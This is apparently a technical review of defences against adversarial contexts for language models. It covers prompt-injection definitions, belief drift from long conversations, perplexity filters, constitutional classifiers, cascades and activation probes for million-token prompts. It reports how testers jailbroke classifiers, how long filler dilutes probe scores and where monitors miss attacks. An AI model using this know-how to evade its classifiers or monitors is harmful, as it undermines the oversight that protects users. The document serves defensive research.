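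The drawback is that a detector can't observe intent. The supplier might have written the same pages to impress human buyers. *PromptSleuth* (2025) uses "intent" more narrowly to mean the task a text asks for, which software can check, and looks for tasks that differ from the user's. This works for an order to forward an invoice, but the supplier's pages don't ask for anything. *SoK* (2026) defines a prompt injection as text an attacker constructs so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority and breaks its developer's policy or departs from the user's aim. This definition also leaves out the supplier's pages, because they contain nothing to treat as an instruction. Content and structure are still useful evidence of intent, though they don't prove it.

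Defining an adversarial context by its effect requires no guess about its author. *ARGUS* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the injected text changes an agent's next action to one that isn't equivalent for the task. This is a sensible way to measure success but a poor way to decide whether a text is an attack, because the same web page would be adversarial for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which fails against most injections, and harmless for Gemini 4 Argon, which resists nearly all of them. Defining by effect would also count conversations that have no attacker as adversarial. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that even leading models can drift from their usual assistant manner in long coding sessions, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found persona drift in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

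Researchers can avoid the confusion by recording whether an input contains an attack separately from whether the attack worked. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) does this with 2,000 prompt injections per model and 1,000 harmless inputs. It compares each detector's scores on the harmless inputs with its scores on successful attacks, and then on failed ones. A detector that gives high scores to both kinds of attack is probably recognising the injection, while one that gives high scores only to successful attacks is probably responding to a change in the model.

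### How far ordinary conversation and reading shift a model

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much a model changes when nobody is trying to break its rules. They define a stated belief as the model's answer to a question about its position, and behaviour as the action it chooses when a task offers several. They asked each question with nothing else in the context, had the model converse or read, and then asked the question again. In their notation, a shift in stated belief is

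$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\to\; p(y \mid x, c),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\varnothing$ an empty context and $c$ the accumulated one. For behaviour, an action $a$ takes the place of $y$.

In the intentional tasks, two models debated a question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The questions came from 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries on which the models tended to disagree. In the non-intentional tasks, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or researched the same works on the web, and was then asked about 51 survey topics such as gun control. The table gives the share of stated beliefs and actions that changed.

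| Model | Debate, stated belief | Debate, behaviour | Reading, stated belief | Reading, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

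One-sided persuasion changed even more of GPT-5's stated beliefs, 72.7% when the other model argued from facts. Web research changed the smallest share, from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the research agents kept short excerpts instead of whole documents. In persuasion, stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept shifting as the conversation went on.

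The debate and reading figures come from different questions, so we can't conclude from them that persuasion has a stronger effect than reading. Shifts also aren't always for the worse. Some of GPT-5's large shift may have been toward caution, because Claude 4 Sonnet often refused the safety queries, and its refusals tended to persuade the other model that the queries were dangerous.

Some of the changes may also be chance. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that the shifts are systematic and follow the direction of the reading. But GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated beliefs after reading. The net movement was 7.2 percentage points toward conservative positions after conservative texts and only 1.4 points toward progressive positions after progressive ones, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. A useful control would be to ask each question twice with no reading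 in between and count how often the answer changes.

The behaviour measure also has a weakness. In one sample task, the model staffed a border checkpoint and denied entry to an applicant who had no documents. A second model, acting as judge, scored the refusal as support for stricter immigration controls, but an official with no view on immigration might have done the same.

The experiment most relevant to the supplier's pages tested what in the text caused the shifts. The researchers replaced the sentences most closely related to each survey topic with a placeholder, which had no consistent effect. Even with 200 such sentences hidden, Grok 4's stated belief shifted in 90% of cases after it read a selection of conservative works. The researchers chose the sentences only by similarity of meaning, so they probably missed some relevant ones. Still, a filter that looks for passages about gun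 control would be a weak defence against a book that changes a model's answers on gun control.

### Choosing a baseline for an affected model

Calling a model affected implies a comparison with its normal behaviour. Geng and colleagues compare it with the same model given an empty context, which is simple and easy to repeat. This comparison is too broad for monitoring real use, because almost every useful conversation changes how a model behaves relative to an empty context. A user's request for replies in French does so, as does a system prompt that limits a company's chatbot to questions about washing machines.

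A closer comparison is the same task with harmless text in place of the suspect text. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection. Its goal is for the trained model to behave the same with an injection in its context as the original model does without it. Behaviour here means whether the agent achieves the user's goal and whether it achieves the attacker's, so differences in phrasing don't count. In a laboratory, this comparison isolates the effect of the injection. In real use, the operator may not know which passage to replace, and a coding session that shifted a model over several hours may contain no such passage. The replacement should also be about as long as the original, because Hadeliya and colleagues changed refusal rates with padding alone.

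The developer's written rules are a third possible baseline. A judge can check a reply against them without running the model again, even if no single passage caused the problem. But a broken rule doesn't show that the context changed the model, which may break the same rule in a fresh conversation because of its training. The rules also don't decide every case. For example, a rule that a model should treat political questions fairly doesn't settle which of two actions at a border checkpoint is correct.

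The written rules are most useful when combined with the harmless-text comparison, which can show that the context changed the model. The rules can then help decide whether the change is harmful.

### Legitimate updates and harmful shifts

Context is useful largely because it changes what a model does. A model given today's train timetable should use it instead of the times it learned in training, and a model asked to play a pirate should talk like one. A useful detector must not flag changes like these.

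For facts, a change should be judged by its reason. *BeliefShift* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish revision based on evidence from drift under conversational pressure. A model has learned something if it changes its answer because the user produced a timetable, but it has only given way if it does so because the user complained four times. In the experiment with hidden sentences, many of Grok 4's political shifts persisted after the most relevant passages were removed, which suggests that they were not simple learning either.

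Another test is relevance. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which studies how saved information about a user alters a model's reasoning, treats a change as appropriate when the information bears on the question and as unwanted sensitivity when it doesn't. A user's nut allergy should change a recipe but not an answer about contract law. The same test applies to roles. The reckless salesman can say what he likes in the comic story, but the role shouldn't affect the model's answer when the user later asks about a real loan.

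Neither test is enough by itself, because a user can also request a role to obtain something forbidden. A model that explains how to make a weapon while playing a pirate has stayed in character but still broken the developer's rules. In some other cases, no rule or test gives a clear answer. AIhub leaves open which of a model's beliefs should change over a long interaction and which should stay fixed.

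### How long a change lasts

A change held only in the context lasts as long as the text that caused it stays in the window, so starting a new conversation ends it. Within the same conversation, the change can continue after the attack stops, because the model's own replies become part of the context. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) suggests that a model's earlier concessions may make further ones more likely, even after the user's messages become milder. Software that summarises a full window may also copy the cause of the change into the summary. It is unclear how quickly a shift fades when harmless text follows it, since Geng and colleagues tested their models only immediately after the conversation or reading.

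Saved memory is text that the software around the model stores and adds to later conversations. A hostile note there can affect every new conversation that loads it, until someone deletes or overwrites the note. *ARGUS* lists memory records among the places where an injection can enter. *DRIFTLENS* notes that some systems save memories without being asked, so users may not know what their saved memory contains. Other users' conversations are unaffected unless they share the same memory.

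A change in the weights affects every conversation with that version of the model and lasts until the developer retrains or replaces it. Training, which changes the weights, is easy to confuse with reading text in the context. The AIhub article, for example, opens by saying that Grok 4 changed its positions after "being trained on" 80,000 words, although the words were only in its context.

Weight changes can also be hard to see in a model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on harmful data with one fine-tuned on no harmful data. With 75% harmful data, a measure of self-interest shifted by 21 percentage points when the model answered at once, but by only about 5 points when it first reasoned for 256 tokens. With entirely harmful data, the shift was 40 points without reasoning and 20 with it. A few normal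 answers therefore don't rule out a weight change, but an operator who still sees the behaviour in repeated tests after clearing the model's context and memory should suspect one.

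## Classifiers that read the text of a conversation

The first filters for adversarial contexts measured how predictable a text was, rather than what it meant. Many attacks in 2023 came from automated searches and contained strings of gibberish. Language models assign a very low probability to such strings, so a filter could catch these attacks by having a model score each prompt before answering it.

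### Perplexity filters

The usual score is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the formula

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to token $w_i$ after reading the earlier ones. If the model gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high.

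*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two versions of the filter on five open chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One version compared the logarithm of the whole prompt's perplexity with a threshold. The other scored short windows of the prompt separately. Windows make a short stretch of gibberish much easier to detect in a long context. Suppose 20 tokens of gibberish with a log-perplexity of 10 sit in a 10,000-token document where the other tokens average 3. The average for the whole document rises only to 3.014, while a window containing only the gibberish scores 10.

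When the search aimed for fluent text as well as a harmful answer, the resulting attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The study still described perplexity filtering on its own as "heavy-handed".

Neither version works well against an attack written in ordinary language, because language models predict ordinary language well. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text. Tightening the threshold doesn't solve this, because code, web addresses and mathematics also score high and would set off false alarms. Many-shot prompts are especially hard for the filter to catch. In Anthropic's 2024 experiments, a language model wrote the invented exchanges, so they were probably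 extremely predictable.

### A written constitution and two classifiers

In practice, a developer who wants a classifier to judge what a text means needs another language model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described how Anthropic trained such models to guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started from a constitution, here a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, the chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts helping someone acquire controlled chemicals.

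A language model without safety training then wrote requests in every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques to train the classifiers on the same content in many forms. They also added a large pool of harmless conversations to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data from it.

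The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier estimated at every token whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the software stopped the reply as soon as the estimate passed a threshold. Its main purpose was to defeat universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. The input classifier was meant to catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

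Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with each. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation is mainly illustrative, since it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard and that the attacker doesn't try again.

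In the main test, about 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the successful reports used many-shot attacks, and the highest-scoring ones mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading. One apparent success came from a software fault that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier was triggered.

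However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved system on a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It refused more than 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same Claude model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But people had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which was far too restrictive to sell, and not the improved system.

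Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post from January 2026, mentions that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers produced one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues reported none, so Anthropic is probably referring to a later public test.

### Why each side looks harmless alone

The reply "Use the second one, and double the amount" could follow a question about washing powder or one about poison. A classifier that reads only the reply can't distinguish the two cases. A long prompt's request may also be unclear until the model answers it. In both situations, detecting the harm requires reading the prompt and reply together, so two accurate classifiers that each read only one of them can both pass the exchange.

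Sharma and colleagues had partly foreseen this and trained the input classifier to block requests for replies that nobody could understand without the input. Attackers still found gaps, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. While the model is writing its reply, this classifier judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

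An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate per query. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old design, which was already expensive.

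### Sending only doubtful cases to the expensive classifier

A cascade reduces the cost by having a cheap classifier check every exchange and pass only the doubtful ones to a more expensive classifier. If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one passes on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2.$$

With $f$ at 5.5% and an initial check that uses almost no compute, this takes about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the compute-heavy classifier on everything.

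The first classifier, which takes less compute, can also have a lower threshold than a classifier working alone. Its false alarms lead to a second reading instead of a refusal, so the user never notices them. The threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks, while the second classifier keeps refusals rare. But the second classifier never receives the attacks that the first one misses, so the cascade can't correct those errors.

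Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two exchange classifiers of different sizes. It used 27.8% as much compute as the old design, and testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in it at nearly the same rate as in the single exchange classifier.

### A probe as the first stage

The final version replaces the small first classifier with an activation probe. For each token $t$ that Claude reads or writes, the probe computes a score

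$$z_t = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{a}_t + b,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ joins the activations from all of the model's layers, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. A positive score means that harm is more likely than not. Since activations depend on the earlier text, the score for one token can reflect the whole exchange. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

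The score for a single token can jump even when the text is harmless, for instance when a chemistry answer mentions a toxic compound. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens. In use, the system keeps a running average that gradually gives older scores less weight, because this requires storing only one number. A single jump has little effect on the average, while a harmful passage raises it for many tokens in a row.

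The training labels caused a second difficulty because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe toward scoring it at 50%.

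To avoid this, the training gives each position a weight that depends on the probe's own averaged score $\bar z_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a probability that doesn't match the label. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

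Suppose an exchange has averaged scores of −4, −2 and 3 at three positions, which gives weights of 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. If the exchange is harmful, the probe correctly scored the harmless opening low and the harmful ending high, and its penalty is only 0.07. Equal weights would have raised the penalty to 2.06, nearly all of it from the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the false alarm at the end gets almost all the weight, and the penalty is 3.03 instead of 1.06. The heavier penalty is appropriate for a system that stops a reply at the first alarm, since a single false alarm would cut off a harmless reply.

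The probe performed worst without averaging or weighting, better with either, and best with both. Using every layer also helped. With all three, and with the probe set to refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This nearly matched a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model, at the same refusal rate. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

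### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score passes the first threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange. The system then decides on the basis of

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the result is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, and the reply would continue if the final threshold were zero. The actual thresholds aren't public.

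Keeping the probe's score at this stage makes sense if the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On the researchers' collection of attacks, the two detectors' scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. Combining them also stopped more attacks than combining two ordinary classifiers, and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to compare the pairs, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But equal weights did almost as well, so the choice of weights can't explain much of the gain.

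Anthropic adds that a model's internal representations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, because most attackers can't see the activations. The correlations are evidence that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, but they don't show how well either works when someone is trying to fool the probe.

### How much the tests can distinguish

The table shows the results that Cunningham and colleagues report for the four systems. The costs are relative to the old design.

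| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. The attacker who found the only high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, and nobody got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

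The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps, but much weaker evidence that the probe made the system safer than the earlier cascade. Queries also aren't independent, because one skilled tester may find several vulnerabilities. In addition, the testers' instructions and rewards changed between systems.

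The reduction in compute is far clearer. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that protecting Claude Opus 4.0 adds roughly 1%.

The refusal figures come from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which let through about 99% of what it received, so the system flagged 0.05% of queries overall. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and reports an 87% drop from the first system. That drop is measured against the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 study, which used a different sample and a classifier for chemical weapons only. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the old design on real traffic, and the version without a probe refused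 even less.

Two published abstracts describe different systems as "production-grade". The abstract in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives the same figures as the January paper: a 40-fold reduction in compute, 0.05% refusals, more than 1,700 hours of testing and eight target questions. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the conference website reports a 5.4-fold reduction, 0.036% refusals and more than 560,000 queries. These figures match the cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the abstract describes probes as a separate exploration.

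### Gaps in the January tests

All of these tests dealt with weapons that could cause mass casualties. A developer can describe the forbidden information about such weapons fairly precisely, and few ordinary users ask for it. Cyberattacks are harder to screen for because a security engineer and a criminal may need the same code. The classifiers are also designed to detect restricted content, not an instruction to forward an invoice or a supplier's pages that quietly influence a shopping agent.

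The testers were volunteers who knew which questions counted and worked for rewards, which reached $35,000 for Constitutional Classifiers++. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such testers are only a subset of possible attackers and might find stronger attacks with a larger incentive. A government that wanted a working method could pay a team for a year and would have no reason to report what it found.

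The biggest gap in the evidence for long contexts is that Cunningham and colleagues, in their detailed study of the probe, cut the roughly 7,000 test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens each, about 2% of a million-token window. The probe may not perform as well on longer texts. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes Google's finding that a standard probe that averages over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in long contexts. Anthropic's probe averages over only a few tokens at a time, so harmless text elsewhere shouldn't dilute its score in the same way. But the score depends on activations, which may differ after 500,000 tokens of other material. The second-stage classifier also has to read the long text, and LongGuard's safety classifiers caught far fewer harmful texts as harmless filler lengthened the input.

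### What later tests found

In January, Anthropic had evidence that attacks on its classifiers often made the model's answers worse as well. Some attacks reduced accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), published in May, describes an attack that avoided this loss. On each of three Claude models, it evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier on 92–100% of 25 test prompts and reduced capability by less than 5%. Going 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak therefore did not guarantee that none existed.

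Human testing may also be falling behind automated testing. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. This is the company's assessment of its own system. If it is right, a developer can find and fix more weaknesses before release, but a well-funded attacker could build something similar.

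In August, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared models across more kinds of harm. It searched for universal jailbreaks in several areas of misuse, both at random and with expert guidance, and counted a jailbreak as universal if more than 75% of attempts succeeded in at least one area. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tested each model together with its safeguards, so the models' own training may partly explain the results.

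When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards switched a user to a less capable model for asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable 5 answered the same question normally a day or so later. The 0.05% refusal rate for weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 therefore may not hold for a newer model with stricter filters and more forbidden subjects.

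Classifiers can be updated quickly once someone finds a weakness. When Fable 5 returned in July after US export controls, it had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier will block new ones. To learn of new techniques, Anthropic pays for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets, according to its 2025 report on its safeguards.

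### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude judge conversations after it replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude answers with the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

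On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flags. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that self-assessment only marks conversations for later review. If it blocked them instead, 10,000 refusals would be too many.

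The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. But the copy of Claude writing the assessment has just read the whole conversation, and if the conversation has changed its behaviour, it may have changed its judgement too. A separate classifier at least starts each check without a history of its own replies in the conversation.

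## Activation probes that search very long prompts

An activation probe scores every token, but its operator needs a single decision about the whole prompt. The rule for combining the token scores largely determines whether the probe can find a short harmful request in a very long document. Averaging can dilute the request's scores with those of the harmless tokens around it, while taking the maximum can cause a false alarm when a few odd tokens score high.

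### Averaging the whole prompt

Anthropic's early work on probes sought a less expensive alternative to separate classifiers. Running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried reusing the main model's activations instead. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons.

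Their simplest probe used mean pooling, which averages over all tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad s_j = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ at one layer, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of learned weights, and $s_j$ is the token's score. A full probe also adds a constant, which shifts every prompt's score equally.

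Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Each token of the request scores +6, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags anything above zero. The average is

$$\frac{50 \times 6 - 899{,}950 \times 1}{900{,}000} \approx -0.9996,$$

almost exactly what the prompt would score without the request. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the same request would give an average of +2.5. With these scores, mean pooling stops working once the prompt reaches 350 tokens.

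In Anthropic's tests, the mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, a model that cost about 0.6% as much to run as the main one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues got better results by leaving the training unchanged and replacing the average with an exponential moving average when the probe was in use:

$$E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j E_j.$$

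$E_j$ is the running average after token $j$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the newest token. Anthropic set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the newest token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. The last ten tokens carry 99.9% of the weight. In the example, the running average climbs from −1 to 5.99 within ten tokens of the request, however long the document is. (Anthropic's version first converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, which doesn't change the principle.)

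This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. Anthropic estimates that the probe itself used about 0.1%, but this figure is illustrative because the model's design is confidential. Another probe performed similarly by reading the activations at the last token of a prompt that ended with an added question, which asked whether the conversation contained harmful biological information. It used more compute, about 3%, because the main model had to process the question.

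### Learning which tokens to weight

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind, a small neural network first transforms the activations $\mathbf{x}_j$ into a shorter list $\mathbf{y}_j$. The probe then computes

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathbf{q}_h^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j}\,(\mathbf{v}_h^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathbf{q}_h^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j}}.$$

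The probe has $H$ heads, each of which computes a separate weighted average of token scores. Each head $h$ has two learned vectors. The vector $\mathbf{v}_h$ produces a score for each token, and $\mathbf{q}_h$ determines that score's weight in the average.

Suppose a single head gives each harmful token $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the 50 harmful tokens receive 89% of the total weight, and the result is about +5.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 receive only 0.8%, and the result is −0.94. To receive half the weight in the long prompt, each harmful token would need 18,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Training on short prompts does little to encourage such extreme weights, because much smaller weights already give the right answer on those prompts.

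The calculation is still cheap on a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs to store only its current average $A$ and its total weight $Z$. When a token with score $v$ and weight $u$ arrives, the update is

$$Z_{\text{new}} = Z + u, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = A + \frac{u}{Z_{\text{new}}}(v - A).$$

After hundreds of thousands of tokens, $Z$ is so large that a new token hardly changes the average unless its weight is enormous.

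### Taking the highest score

Kramár and colleagues avoid dilution with a design called MultiMax. It drops the weighted average and keeps only the highest token score from each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{1 \le j \le n}\mathbf{v}_h^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j.$$

With one head, the example scores +6 whether the document has 1,000 tokens or 900,000. Adding harmless text can't lower the score but can raise it, because each added token is another chance of an unusually high score.

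A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. For one head, this maximum of rolling means is

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-L+1}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-L+1}^{t} a_j}, \qquad f_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \bar{v}_t,$$

where $L$ is the window length, $t$ is the position of the window's last token, $v_j = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j$ is the token's score and $a_j = e^{\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j}$ is its attention weight. Kramár and colleagues used windows of ten tokens and, in the probe they selected for further study, ten heads. The best window in the example lies entirely within the request, so it scores +6. A single harmless token that happened to score +6 among neighbours at −1 would bring its window only to −0.3, if all ten tokens had equal weight.

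Windows don't remove the risk of false alarms. Suppose each harmless window has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and the windows are independent. A prompt with 900,000 windows then sets off a false alarm with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.9} \approx 59\%.$$

For a prompt with 1,000 windows, the probability of a false alarm is 0.1%. A developer who tested only short prompts would think this threshold is safe. Reducing the long prompt's probability to 1% would require a false alarm rate of about one in 90 million per window. Real windows aren't independent, because they overlap and often contain similar text, so only a test on long prompts can show how serious the problem is.

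### A test with 900,000-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues ran such a test on Gemini 2.5 Flash with requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from a layer halfway through the model, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all short single prompts. They also used shorter prompts to set the thresholds.

For the long harmless prompts, they took real coding requests and added code from public repositories until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The table shows the results for several probes and for three Gemini models used as ordinary text classifiers.

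| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |
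| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 16.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 11.37% |

The mean and attention probes did reasonably well on short attacks and missed most of the long ones, as expected from the dilution example. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, which contradicts their statement that it raises too many alarms on long contexts.

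Taking a maximum produced false positives instead. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged most of the long harmless prompts, although its false positive rate on ordinary short prompts was only 1.12%. The exponential moving average caught nearly all the long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

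The selected probe's false positive rate rose only from 0.7% on ordinary short prompts to 1.23% on long ones. If false alarms had occurred independently in each window, the rate should have risen far more. The false alarms probably come from a few kinds of text that set off the probe at any length.

The test was fairly small. Most of the published percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, so the selected probe probably missed seven of them. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1% to 6%, and the difference between this probe and the attention probe trained on long prompts could be due to chance.

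### Whether to train on long prompts

Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed it but made training 22 times as expensive. The difficulty is storing the activations. If a layer has 4,096 activations per token at two bytes each, which is plausible for a large model, a prompt of a million tokens needs about 8 gigabytes. A thousand such prompts would need about 8 terabytes, so the training software has to keep moving data in and out of the processors' memory. A company could afford this for one final probe, but not easily for thousands of experimental designs.

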